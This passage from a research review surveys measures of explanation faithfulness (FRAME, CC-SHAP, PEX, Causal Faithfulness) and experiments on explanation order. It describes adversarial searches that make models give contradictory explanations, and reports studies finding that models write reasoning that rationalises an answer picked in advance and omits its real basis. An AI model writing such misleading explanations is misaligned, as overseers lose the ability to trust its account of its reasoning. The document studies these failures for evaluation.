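Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested the score itself. They needed a rationale whose correct score they knew in advance, so they used the model's own label. If the model answers "house", the rationale is just "house". This rationale is as consistent with the label as possible, so it should get the highest score. The score should change if the rationale's meaning changes, but not if it is only reworded. The score also shouldn't depend on whether the model's label is correct.

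Like Wiegreffe and colleagues, they trained one T5 observer on inputs alone and another on inputs with rationales, both to predict the correct labels. They counted how often each observer's predictions matched the model's labels. They also proposed an alternative in which the observers start from random weights and learn to predict the model's labels.

| | Observers | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 options | CoS-E, 5 options |
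|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when the rationale is the label | pretrained | −1.70 | 17.93 | 21.16 |
| | not pretrained | 54.77 | 23.83 | 23.48 |
| Change in score when the meaning changes | pretrained | 40.53 | 83.09 | 84.14 |
| | not pretrained | 40.83 | 26.21 | 25.55 |
| Gap between correct and wrong labels | pretrained | 20.18 | 27.56 | 22.61 |
| | not pretrained | 1.85 | 5.37 | 6.28 |

The last two rows matter most for the two association tests. With pretrained observers, the score differs by 20 to 28 points depending on whether the label was correct, even though the rationale always states the label. A fall in rationale quality under noise or masking may therefore come mostly from a fall in label accuracy.

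Chan and colleagues' alternative largely removes this gap, but it responds less to changes in meaning on CoS-E. Its high score on e-SNLI also partly reflects how much room the observer has to improve. A pretrained observer that already predicts about 90% of the labels from the input can gain only about ten points from a rationale, while an observer without pretraining can gain much more.

The researchers also tried the alternative on people. They shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp") to stop volunteers from using what they already knew about language. Giving the volunteers the model's label as a rationale then raised their accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 points for ordinary text.

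Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no score of this type can fully capture faithfulness, because the rationale that scores best only repeats the label and reveals almost nothing about the model's reasoning. This also favors predict-then-explain models, which already have the label when they generate the rationale.

### CC-SHAP: comparing input contributions in both orders

Parcalabescu and Frank kept the idea behind feature importance agreement but dropped the retraining and the quality score. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation, and it works whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

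The contributions are Shapley values. To estimate one, they mask different subsets of the input and average how much the probability of an output token changes when a particular input token is present. Write φⱼ for the Shapley value of input token j. The calculation has three steps:

- rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, which puts the contributions to each output token on the same scale
- cⱼ = the average of rⱼ over all the output tokens in the answer, or over all those in the explanation
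- CC-SHAP = 1 − the cosine distance between the answer's list of cⱼ and the explanation's

CC-SHAP lies between −1 and 1. Suppose "leans", "touching" and "truck" contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the label. CC-SHAP is 0.97 if they contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the explanation, and 0.15 if they contribute −0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. On e-SNLI, the scores were:

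| | Base model, answer first | Base model, explanation first | Chat model, answer first | Chat model, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

Chat training changes the scores more than order does for every model except Falcon 7B, where the two effects are the same size. Across all eleven models, including GPT-2, the average score is 0.05 with the answer first and 0.04 with the explanation first. On ComVE, a task about statements that contradict common sense, explaining first looks slightly better, at 0.06 against 0.03, but this advantage disappears without GPT-2, which performed at chance on that task. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, answering first scores higher,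 at 0.06 against −0.01.

All these scores are low, and many of the models could barely do the tasks. On e-SNLI, where guessing gives 33%, their accuracy ranged from 21% to 54%. The results don't show much about how a competent model connects its answers with its explanations.

CC-SHAP is also a poor measure of the difference between the two orders. It compares contributions from the original input, so it leaves out how much the explanation contributes to the answer. A model that took its answer entirely from a rationale it had already written could score low, because the question would contribute little to the answer directly.

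Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP and the other tests they examined measure self-consistency. A model's answers and explanations can be consistent even if different internal processes produce them. Parcalabescu and Frank regard CC-SHAP as a step towards measuring faithfulness because it at least examines how the model uses its input.

Yeo and colleagues argue that masking arbitrary subsets of words, as CC-SHAP does, produces inputs unlike anything the model has seen. In their alternative, Causal Faithfulness, they change a few words so that the answer changes, for example from "blue curtains" to "red curtains". They then copy the model's internal state from the original run into the altered run, one token and one layer at a time, and record how far each copy restores the original output. They do this for both the answer and the explanation to measure how much each state matters to each,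 and the score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of measurements.

The experiments covered only explanations written after the answer. CC-SHAP and Causal Faithfulness are built on the same idea but lead to very different conclusions about the same two Gemma 2 chat models. On CoS-E, CC-SHAP fell from 0.89 for the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.15 for the 27-billion-parameter one, while Causal Faithfulness fell only from 0.39 to 0.37.

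### Same answer, different reason

Association tests should distinguish between two models that give the same answer for different reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such pairs by changing what a model treats as true, mainly through statements in the prompt. One version treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that mentions research is faithful only for the first version. Zaman and Srivastava counted how often a measure scored the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

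On these factual questions, when the answer came first, CC-SHAP gave the better score to the faithful explanation 55.4% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 54.0% for Gemma 2 9B. When the explanation came first, the figures were 55.9% and 59.8%. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, CC-SHAP did not do significantly better than chance in either order.

CC-SHAP did far better on one task, analogies between capital cities, but only with Gemma, where it scored 89.8% and 93.9%. With Qwen it scored 34.5% and 31.8%, well below chance. Zaman and Srivastava found signs that their changes to the models often failed on that task, so neither result is very reliable. Across all the tasks, switching the order changed CC-SHAP's success rate by less than six points.

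### PEX: scoring an explanation by reversing the order

The most recent of these measures, from 2025, tests whether an explanation supports the model's answer over the alternative. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé give the example of GPT-4 explaining why a hotel review is genuine and also why it is fake, pointing to the review's positive language both times. A reason that fits both answers equally well can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

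Their measure, PEX (Prediction-EXplanation consistency), is a logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. For a question q, an answer a and an explanation e:

PEX = log [ P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, not a) ]

By Bayes' rule, this equals the log-odds of the answer with the explanation in view, minus the log-odds without it:

PEX = log [ P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e) ] − log [ P(a | q) / P(not a | q) ]

If the explanation raises the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.95, PEX is about 2.5. Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent and scores below zero as inconsistent.

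They used the second formula because probabilities of whole texts are less reliable and depend on length. The model answers first and explains afterwards, but to compute the score they put the explanation before the answer in a new prompt. PEX therefore measures how the explanation would affect the answer in an explain-then-predict prompt, even though it had no influence on the original answer. The two formulas are equal only if all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, which is not guaranteed when a language model is given two different prompts.

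Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned three models to detect fake hotel and product reviews. By their PEX measure, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's. But a negative score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation supports the other answer. If a model is 99% sure of its answer without the explanation and 95% sure with it, PEX is about −1.65. Fine-tuned classifiers are often very confident, so drops like this could account for some of the negative scores.

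They then trained the models to prefer explanations with high PEX scores. Llama 2's average on the hotel reviews rose from −3.9 to 2.7. To check whether the new explanations were more informative, they trained a second model to imitate the classifier from 10 or 20 examples with explanations, then tested it on new reviews without explanations. Its F1 score, a measure of how well it reproduced the classifier's labels, was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than with the old explanations. The same classifier produced the labels throughout, so the training made the explanations more informative about the labels without changing how the classifier chose them.

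## Models that give contradictory explanations

Researchers can also compare a model's explanations for different inputs, which requires no access to the model's internals. If a model explains one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside", at least one explanation is false.

In *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues built an automatic search for contradictory explanations. They ran it on the explain-first model with attention from the 2018 e-SNLI experiments. Because that model predicts the label from the explanation alone, it is a good test of whether explaining first prevents contradictions.

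### How the search works

For the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and correctly answered "entailment". The search tries to find another hypothesis, for the same premise, that makes the model write the opposite:

1. Train a second network to work backwards. It reads a premise and an explanation, and writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
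2. Turn the model's explanation into a list of statements that contradict it.
3. Give the backwards network the premise and each of these statements, and collect the hypotheses it writes.
4. Give the original model the premise with each new hypothesis.
5. Check whether its new explanation exactly matches a statement on the list.

Camburu and colleagues wrote the contradictory statements in step 2 in two ways. The first was to delete a "not" or "n't" from the explanation. They didn't add negations, because that can produce ungrammatical sentences. The second was to swap the templates that e-SNLI explanations tend to follow for each label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" fits a contradiction template, and putting its verbs into an entailment template gives "Eat implies sleep". The result is often clumsy, but the backwards network was trained on human-written hypotheses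 and usually produced a sensible one anyway. Camburu and colleagues left out the 2.6% of test items for which neither method worked.

The snowboarding explanation has the entailment form "X is Y", which becomes "X is not Y". From the negated statement, the backwards network wrote the hypothesis "The guy is outside". The original model then wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and answered "contradiction".

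The premise stays fixed while the hypothesis changes, so the model gives contradictory explanations for two different inputs that describe the same scene. Keeping the scene fixed matters when an explanation refers to it, because "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" contradict each other only if the image is the same. It matters less for general claims like the one about snowboarding.

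### How often the search succeeded

The search started from the 9,824 test items and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Several hypotheses often led to the same pair, and removing duplicates left 540. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82. Most of the unrealistic hypotheses repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training."

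That gives an estimate of 0.82 × 540, or about 443 pairs, which is 4.51% of the number of test items. The percentage is rough because one item can produce more than one distinct pair. The search also misses any contradiction worded differently from the listed statements.

Camburu and colleagues found no contradictions when they searched by hand. They read the explanations for the first 50 test items, then turned to three topics on which the automatic search had found contradictions, reading 20 explanations that mentioned a woman, 16 about snowboarding and the only one about a prisoner. Finally, they tried some sentence pairs that other models had labeled incorrectly. When the premise had a bird above water and the hypothesis a swan, the model wrote "Not all birds are a swan." When they swapped the two, it wrote "A swan is a bird." The samples were small, but they suggest that someone reading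 the model's ordinary output would rarely notice a contradiction.

### Why explaining first did not prevent contradictions

Generating the explanation first made the label depend on it. When the model wrote that snowboarding is not done outside, its label network received only that sentence as input and predicted "contradiction", even though the snowboarder is plainly outside. The false explanation probably caused the wrong label.

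But an explain-then-predict model writes each explanation from a single premise and hypothesis, without access to its explanations for other inputs. Explaining first therefore can't prevent contradictory explanations, and it can pass the contradiction on to the labels.

Camburu and colleagues suggest that when a model gives a contradictory pair of explanations, at least one of them may be unfaithful, or the model may have used a faulty decision process for at least one of the inputs. Both can be true.

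They illustrate this with a model that answers questions about images. When asked whether an image contains an animal, the model answers "yes" and explains that there is a dog in the image. When asked whether it can see a husky in the same image, it answers "no" and explains that there is no dog. If the image does contain a dog, the model may have detected it for the first question and missed it for the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in how the model recognises dogs. Alternatively, the model may have detected the dog both times, rejected "husky" for some other reason, and written an explanation unrelated to that reason. The output is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the contradiction alone which one happened.

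In the snowboarding model, the explanation came first and the label network used it, but we still don't know why the first network wrote that explanation. It may have got the relation between snowboarding and being outside wrong. Or something in the wording of the hypothesis may have led it to use the form typical of contradictions and then fill in the topic. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, leaves this question for future work.

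### Attacking a label-first model

In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) attacked WT5, a predict-then-explain model from Narang and colleagues. The 2019 study did not attack a model of this type. The 2023 paper also attacked CAGE, which explains first, and NILE, which writes an explanation for every label before choosing one.

They replaced the label templates with rules that work on other datasets too. Their attack adds negations as well as removing them, replaces adjectives and adverbs with their opposites, and replaces the last noun in an explanation with an unrelated one. The opposites and unrelated nouns come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and word relations. On CoS-E, they kept the question and the correct answer fixed and changed the two wrong options.

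WT5 contradicted itself in much the same way as the 2018 model. For a premise about a man riding a dirt bike through the air, it labelled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike," but labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

| Model | Dataset | Test items with a contradiction | Attempts that succeeded |
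|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.27% |
| WT5, label first | e-SNLI | 12.88% | 1.70% |
| CAGE, explanation first | CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| WT5, label first | CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.12% |

An attempt is one contradictory statement that the attack tries to make the model write. The e-SNLI figures for test items exclude an estimated share of unnatural hypotheses.

WT5 has the highest share of affected items on both datasets, but this is weak evidence that giving the label first makes contradictions more likely. On e-SNLI, a larger share of the attempts succeeded against NILE than against WT5, so NILE's lower share of affected items probably reflects how few statements the attack found to try. The models also differ in their pretrained networks and training.

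The choice of attack matters more than any of these differences. With WT5, the original 2019 attack found contradictions on only 2.19% of the e-SNLI items and took ten days because it tried 24 million statements. The new attack tried 88,000 statements and found contradictions on 12.88% of the items in 40 minutes. Under the original attack, the label-first WT5 seems more consistent than the explain-first model of 2018 (2.19% against 4.51%), but the two networks are also very different, and the two studies calculated their rates differently.

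A model with better explanations can also produce more contradictions. Human judges scored WT5's explanations on CoS-E at 0.55 out of 1 and CAGE's at 0.43, but WT5 produced more than twice as many contradictions under the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later extended this kind of attack to two models that explain their answers about images. Rewording the questions and making very small changes to the images both led to contradictory explanations.

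The best evidence comparing the two orders within one model is still a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which checked the model's explanations against its answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. The figures below are the percentages of related questions on which the model's answer agreed with its explanation.

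| Task | Model | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Factual questions | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better reply | GPT-3.5 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Choosing the better reply | GPT-4 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Explaining first does slightly better in three of the four rows, but the largest difference, 2.8 points, favours answering first. In every case, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made more difference than the order did.

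### Giving the model the missing fact

Jang and colleagues noticed that the contradictory explanations usually went against common sense, so they tried giving the models relevant facts. For each thing mentioned in the fixed part of the input, they looked up related facts in ConceptNet and added the one with the highest weight to the input as a sentence. The weighting favoured types of relation that were rare among the retrieved facts.

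When given the added fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, WT5 labelled both dirt-bike hypotheses as entailment and gave the same explanation for both. Overall, adding facts prevented contradictions in 58% of the examples where the attack had found them, but about a fifth of the contradictions it found afterwards were new. The share of affected items fell from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE and from 0.42% to 0.11% for CAGE. The drop for WT5 on e-SNLI, from 12.88% to 11.45%, was not statistically significant.

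The cases it fixed fit the second reading, in which the model's factual knowledge is unreliable and its explanations reflect this. But they don't prove it, because the added sentence also gives the model wording to copy into its explanation. Even indirect facts seemed to help. NILE contradicted itself about whether a dog is a bird, but stopped when it was given the fact that a dog is not a cat.

### A comparison and its reverse

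These attacks search for inputs that produce contradictions, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found similar contradictions in larger models with plain questions. They asked each model to compare two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then asked the same question with the two things swapped. The model had to reason step by step before answering "yes" or "no", so this is again explain-then-predict. Since the questions exclude ties, giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

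In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered "no" 126 times out of 200, this time often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

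The dataset has 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5 points;
- the question it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

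| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

Ambiguous questions could account for part of these low rates. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the ambiguity filter and judged 2% of them ambiguous. For over half of the models, less than 2% of pairs were flagged. In one flagged pair, DeepSeek R1 compared the latitudes of Carson City, Nevada, and Cape May County, New Jersey. The middle of the county is south of Carson City, but the county's northern tip is north of the city. R1 used the tip for one question and the middle for the other, and mostly answered "no" to both.

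Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the high rates. Letting the models answer "N/A" when neither answer was clearly right lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's only to 12.81%.

### Changed facts and changed arguments

The two readings of a contradiction apply here too. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often lean towards an answer from the start and then write reasoning to support it, which would make the reasoning unfaithful. But they also consider that swapping the two things in the question may change which facts a model recalls. The answer would then follow from those facts, and the reasoning would be faithful even though the model's recall is unreliable.

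One of their examples is hard to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, said 25 times out of 25 that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*. Asked the reverse, it said 23 times out of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated the other film to 1990 in one response and 2013 in another. When asked only for that film's date, with extended thinking off, it said it had no specific information. Random guesses at the date would not have led to "yes" 48 times out of 50. Still, the phrase "released later than" could bias the model toward recalling a later date for the first film, and the model would then be answering from that date.

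Contradictory explanations are better evidence of unfaithful reasoning when the facts they cite stay the same, because differences in recall can't explain the contradiction. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to sort the flagged pairs. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the argument changed but the facts didn't in a median of 18% of pairs, as with the river and the salt flat. Only the facts changed in a median of 52%, and those cases could reflect either unfaithful reasoning or differences in recall.

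They also tried to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B would answer "yes" to each type of question, using its internal state while it read the prompt, before it began to reason. The best predictor explained about two thirds of the variation on types of question it hadn't been trained on. This suggests that some of the lean exists before the model writes anything, although the figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best from many layers and positions. It also concerns the average answer to a type of question, so it doesn't show that the answer to any particular question is already determined.

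Even if a model leans towards an answer early, its written reasoning could still affect the final answer. A model might lean towards "yes", write a date that supports "yes", and then take its answer from that date. The answer would depend causally on the reasoning, but the reasoning would leave out why the model chose the date. Arcuschin and colleagues say that they have not established the direction of causation.

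### Measurements from 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better. Part of the improvement may come from knowing more facts. The method can only flag a pair if the model usually gets one of the two questions wrong, so a model that knows both release dates will pass even if it picks its answers before reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that tests that rely on errors will therefore become uninformative as models improve. However, accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between models. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged 1.84% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.45% for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate on the comparison questions.

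*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead counts highly misleading explanations, which are those that mislead all five predictor models. This method does not need wrong answers. Such explanations occurred in 5.8% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% with Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% with GPT-5.2 and 7.8% with Gemini 3 Pro. The rate was 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B, but among the proprietary models the larger ones were not consistently better.

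These figures can't be compared directly with the rates of flagged pairs. The two cases in this test differ in real details, so a model can change its answer for a good reason it didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reversal in the self-driving car dilemma is closer to a true contradiction, since the two cases differed only in the sexes of the pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

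The wider data give little support for reading such cases as signs that models hide their biases. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the two people differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the factors that matter most.

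Developers can try to train these contradictions away by changing the answers to fit the explanation or the explanation to fit the answers. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) took the first approach. If the model had explained that sparrows can fly because all birds can, the training data included the answer that penguins can fly too. This made LLaMA 2 13B's explanations 10.0% more consistent, in relative terms, on the four training datasets and 4.5% more consistent on seven others. The drawback is that the model learns to be consistent with a false claim, as in the penguin example.

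Hase and Potts (2026) took the second approach in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They rewarded a model for reasoning that let another model predict its answers to related questions, including inverted ones that asked for the least of something instead of the most. When the reasoning misled the predictor, the model rewrote it. They also trained on some of the model's existing answers to the related questions to keep those answers stable.

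On these related questions, the training raised the predictor's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The gain was 35 points on a different test, where the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the reasoning had to show whether the hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the 35-point gain as if it came from inverted questions, but the 2-point gain is the relevant one for the kind of contradictions they study. Hase and Potts also found that, before this training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

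## Moving the explanation within a prompt

Researchers can also change the order without training a model. In few-shot prompting, they put a few worked examples before the question, and the model continues in the same format. For the man leaning over the truck, an example might read "Leaning over a truck involves touching it, so the answer is entailment" in an explain-then-predict prompt, and "Entailment, because leaning over a truck involves touching it" in a predict-then-explain prompt.

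Both prompts go to the same network with the same weights, so the two orders no longer differ in training objective, network size or number of explained training examples. In both orders, the model also has the original input in context when it predicts the label.

The explanations in the worked examples can affect the answer under either order, because the model reads them before it answers. Only an explain-then-predict prompt also has the model write its own explanation of the question before answering. Some experiments therefore include a third prompt whose examples have labels but no explanations. If a predict-then-explain prompt does better than this one, the gain must come from the explanations in the examples, because the model writes its own explanation only after answering.

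### Three reading tasks and four models

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared all three kinds of prompt on 250 test questions from each of three datasets:

- SYNTH consists of artificial puzzles. One passage includes the facts that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question is who hangs out with a student.
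- AdvHotpot has questions that require two paragraphs of text, mixed with two misleading paragraphs. Ye and Durrett chose a balance of questions that InstructGPT got right and wrong.
- The third dataset is e-SNLI, with its human-written explanations.

The prompts contained 16, 6 and 32 worked examples respectively. OPT and GPT-3 were trained only as ordinary language models, while InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 were also trained on instructions and human annotations. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over three to five sets of worked examples.

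| Model | Explanations | SYNTH | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | none | 40.5 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| | before the answer | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| | after the answer | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | none | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| | before the answer | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
| | after the answer | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | none | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| | before the answer | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
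| | after the answer | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | none | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| | before the answer | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| | after the answer | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

Explaining first scored higher than answering first in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all four on AdvHotpot. But the largest gap, 17.6 points for InstructGPT on e-SNLI, favours answering first. Ye and Durrett conclude that the better order depends on the task.

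Comparison with prompts that had no explanations helps separate the sources of text-davinci-002's gains. On SYNTH, accuracy rose by 9 points with explanations after the answer and by 15 with explanations before it. So the model could get more than half of the improvement without writing an explanation before its answer. On the other two tasks, explanations after the answer changed accuracy by half a point or less, and only explaining first helped. The gain on e-SNLI is uncertain, though, because the explain-first score had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the sets of examples.

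On e-SNLI, InstructGPT's accuracy was 15 points lower when it explained first than when it gave no explanation, but it did not fall when the explanation came after the answer. This difference is much larger than the variation between sets of examples. The explanations InstructGPT wrote before answering probably led it to choose wrong labels, though moving the explanations within the worked examples may also have had some effect by itself.

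### Factual explanations and consistent explanations

Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations in two ways. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the passage, and consistent if the model's answer follows from it. On SYNTH they could check both automatically. These are the percentages of explanations that passed:

| Model | Factual, explanation first | Factual, answer first | Consistent, explanation first | Consistent, answer first |
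|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2 | 64.0 | 47.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 64.8 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 96.4 |

In all four models, explanations written before the answer were more often factual, but less often consistent with the answer, than explanations written after it. A likely reason is that a model that hasn't answered yet mostly copies facts from the passage, whether or not they help answer the question. Once it has answered, it writes facts that would support that answer, and sometimes the passage doesn't contain them.

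More than half of OPT's answers did not follow from the explanation it had just written, which is evidence against the idea that an explanation written first determines the answer. InstructGPT made a similar error on an AdvHotpot question that asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, then answered "George Atzerodt", although those dates make Johnson older. The explanation may still have influenced such answers, for example by making a name more probable.

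The pattern on SYNTH did not hold on AdvHotpot, where InstructGPT's explanations were more often factual (79.6% against 69.2%) and more often consistent (91.2% against 82.0%) when they came before the answer.

An explanation written after the answer can still be useful as a check, because a wrong answer usually comes with a false explanation if the two are consistent. When InstructGPT answered first on SYNTH, the factuality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer in 89.6% of cases, compared with 66.5% when it explained first. Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most probable answers and rejected any whose explanation contradicted the passage, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The explanation affected the final answer here, but through a program outside the model.

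### Reasoning placed after the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found much larger gains from explaining first, mostly on arithmetic and other tasks with several steps. They put the reasoning after the answer to test whether worked examples with reasoning help only by activating knowledge from pretraining. If so, the reasoning should help just as much in either position. In another control, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation without any reasoning in words.

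The figures are accuracies for LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters. The first four datasets contain maths word problems.

| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning after | Dots before | Reasoning before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 30.7 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 46.6 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| Joining last letters | 5.8 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 77.5 |
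| Tracking coin flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 99.6 |

Putting the reasoning after the answer worked about as well as leaving it out, except on the letter task, where it did worse. Neither the worked examples nor the extra computation produced the gain on its own, which is strong evidence that LaMDA used the reasoning it wrote.

One GSM8K-style problem shows what the reasoning contributes. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA reasoned first, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9. When it wrote only an equation before answering, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6.

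Lampinen and colleagues (2022) used worked examples in which the explanation follows the answer. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, cite their work among several results in which explaining after the prediction did better than chain of thought.

This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' control. An explained example can help a model work out what a task requires, even if the explanation comes after the answer. But it can't supply an intermediate result such as Mike's 5 points, because that number is specific to the new question. As with the distilled students, writing the explanation first helps most when the answer depends on such results. Otherwise, the extra text adds little and can lead the model to a wrong answer.

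The difference also appears within a single model. Wei and colleagues found that chain of thought raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 33.8% to 91.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. It lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.8% on single-operation problems and from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA.

The intermediate results also have to be right for explaining first to help. SYNTH requires a model to combine two facts, yet explaining first lowered OPT's accuracy by 11 points. Wei and colleagues likewise found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made most models under 10 billion parameters less accurate.

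Newer models show a similar limit on GSM8K. Sin and colleagues tested ten open models, which averaged 27.2% accuracy when asked only for the answer and 27.3% when also told to justify it afterwards. The same instruction helped more on harder competition problems. Sin and colleagues didn't compare it with asking for the reasoning first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a structured reasoning prompt that stopped working on a single puzzle, about a car wash, when the model had to state its conclusion first.

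### Disagreement and sentiment

People often disagree about which natural language inference label is correct. Jiang and colleagues collected LiveNLI, a dataset in which annotators chose one or more labels and explained their choices, whereas the e-SNLI workers justified a label they were given. The researchers then used 11 LiveNLI items as worked examples for text-davinci-003 and tested whether it could predict every label that a substantial share of people chose.

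| Prompt | Exactly right | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 25.25% | 1.92 |
| Answer first | 24.70% | 1.78 |
| Explanation first | 19.90% | 1.90 |

Explaining first was significantly less accurate than answering first (p = 0.03). It also produced more labels per item, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model considers more labels possible when it explains first.

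That interpretation is doubtful. The label counts are averages over two random splits with standard deviations of about 0.3, much larger than the difference of 0.12. The model also gave the most labels when it wrote no explanation, which Jiang and colleagues suggest is because it didn't have to explain each one. The same reasoning could account for the low count in the answer-first prompt, where the model has to explain every extra label afterwards.

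Explanations written before the model's label supported it about as often as those written afterwards (80.9% versus 81.4% in a sample of 35 items).

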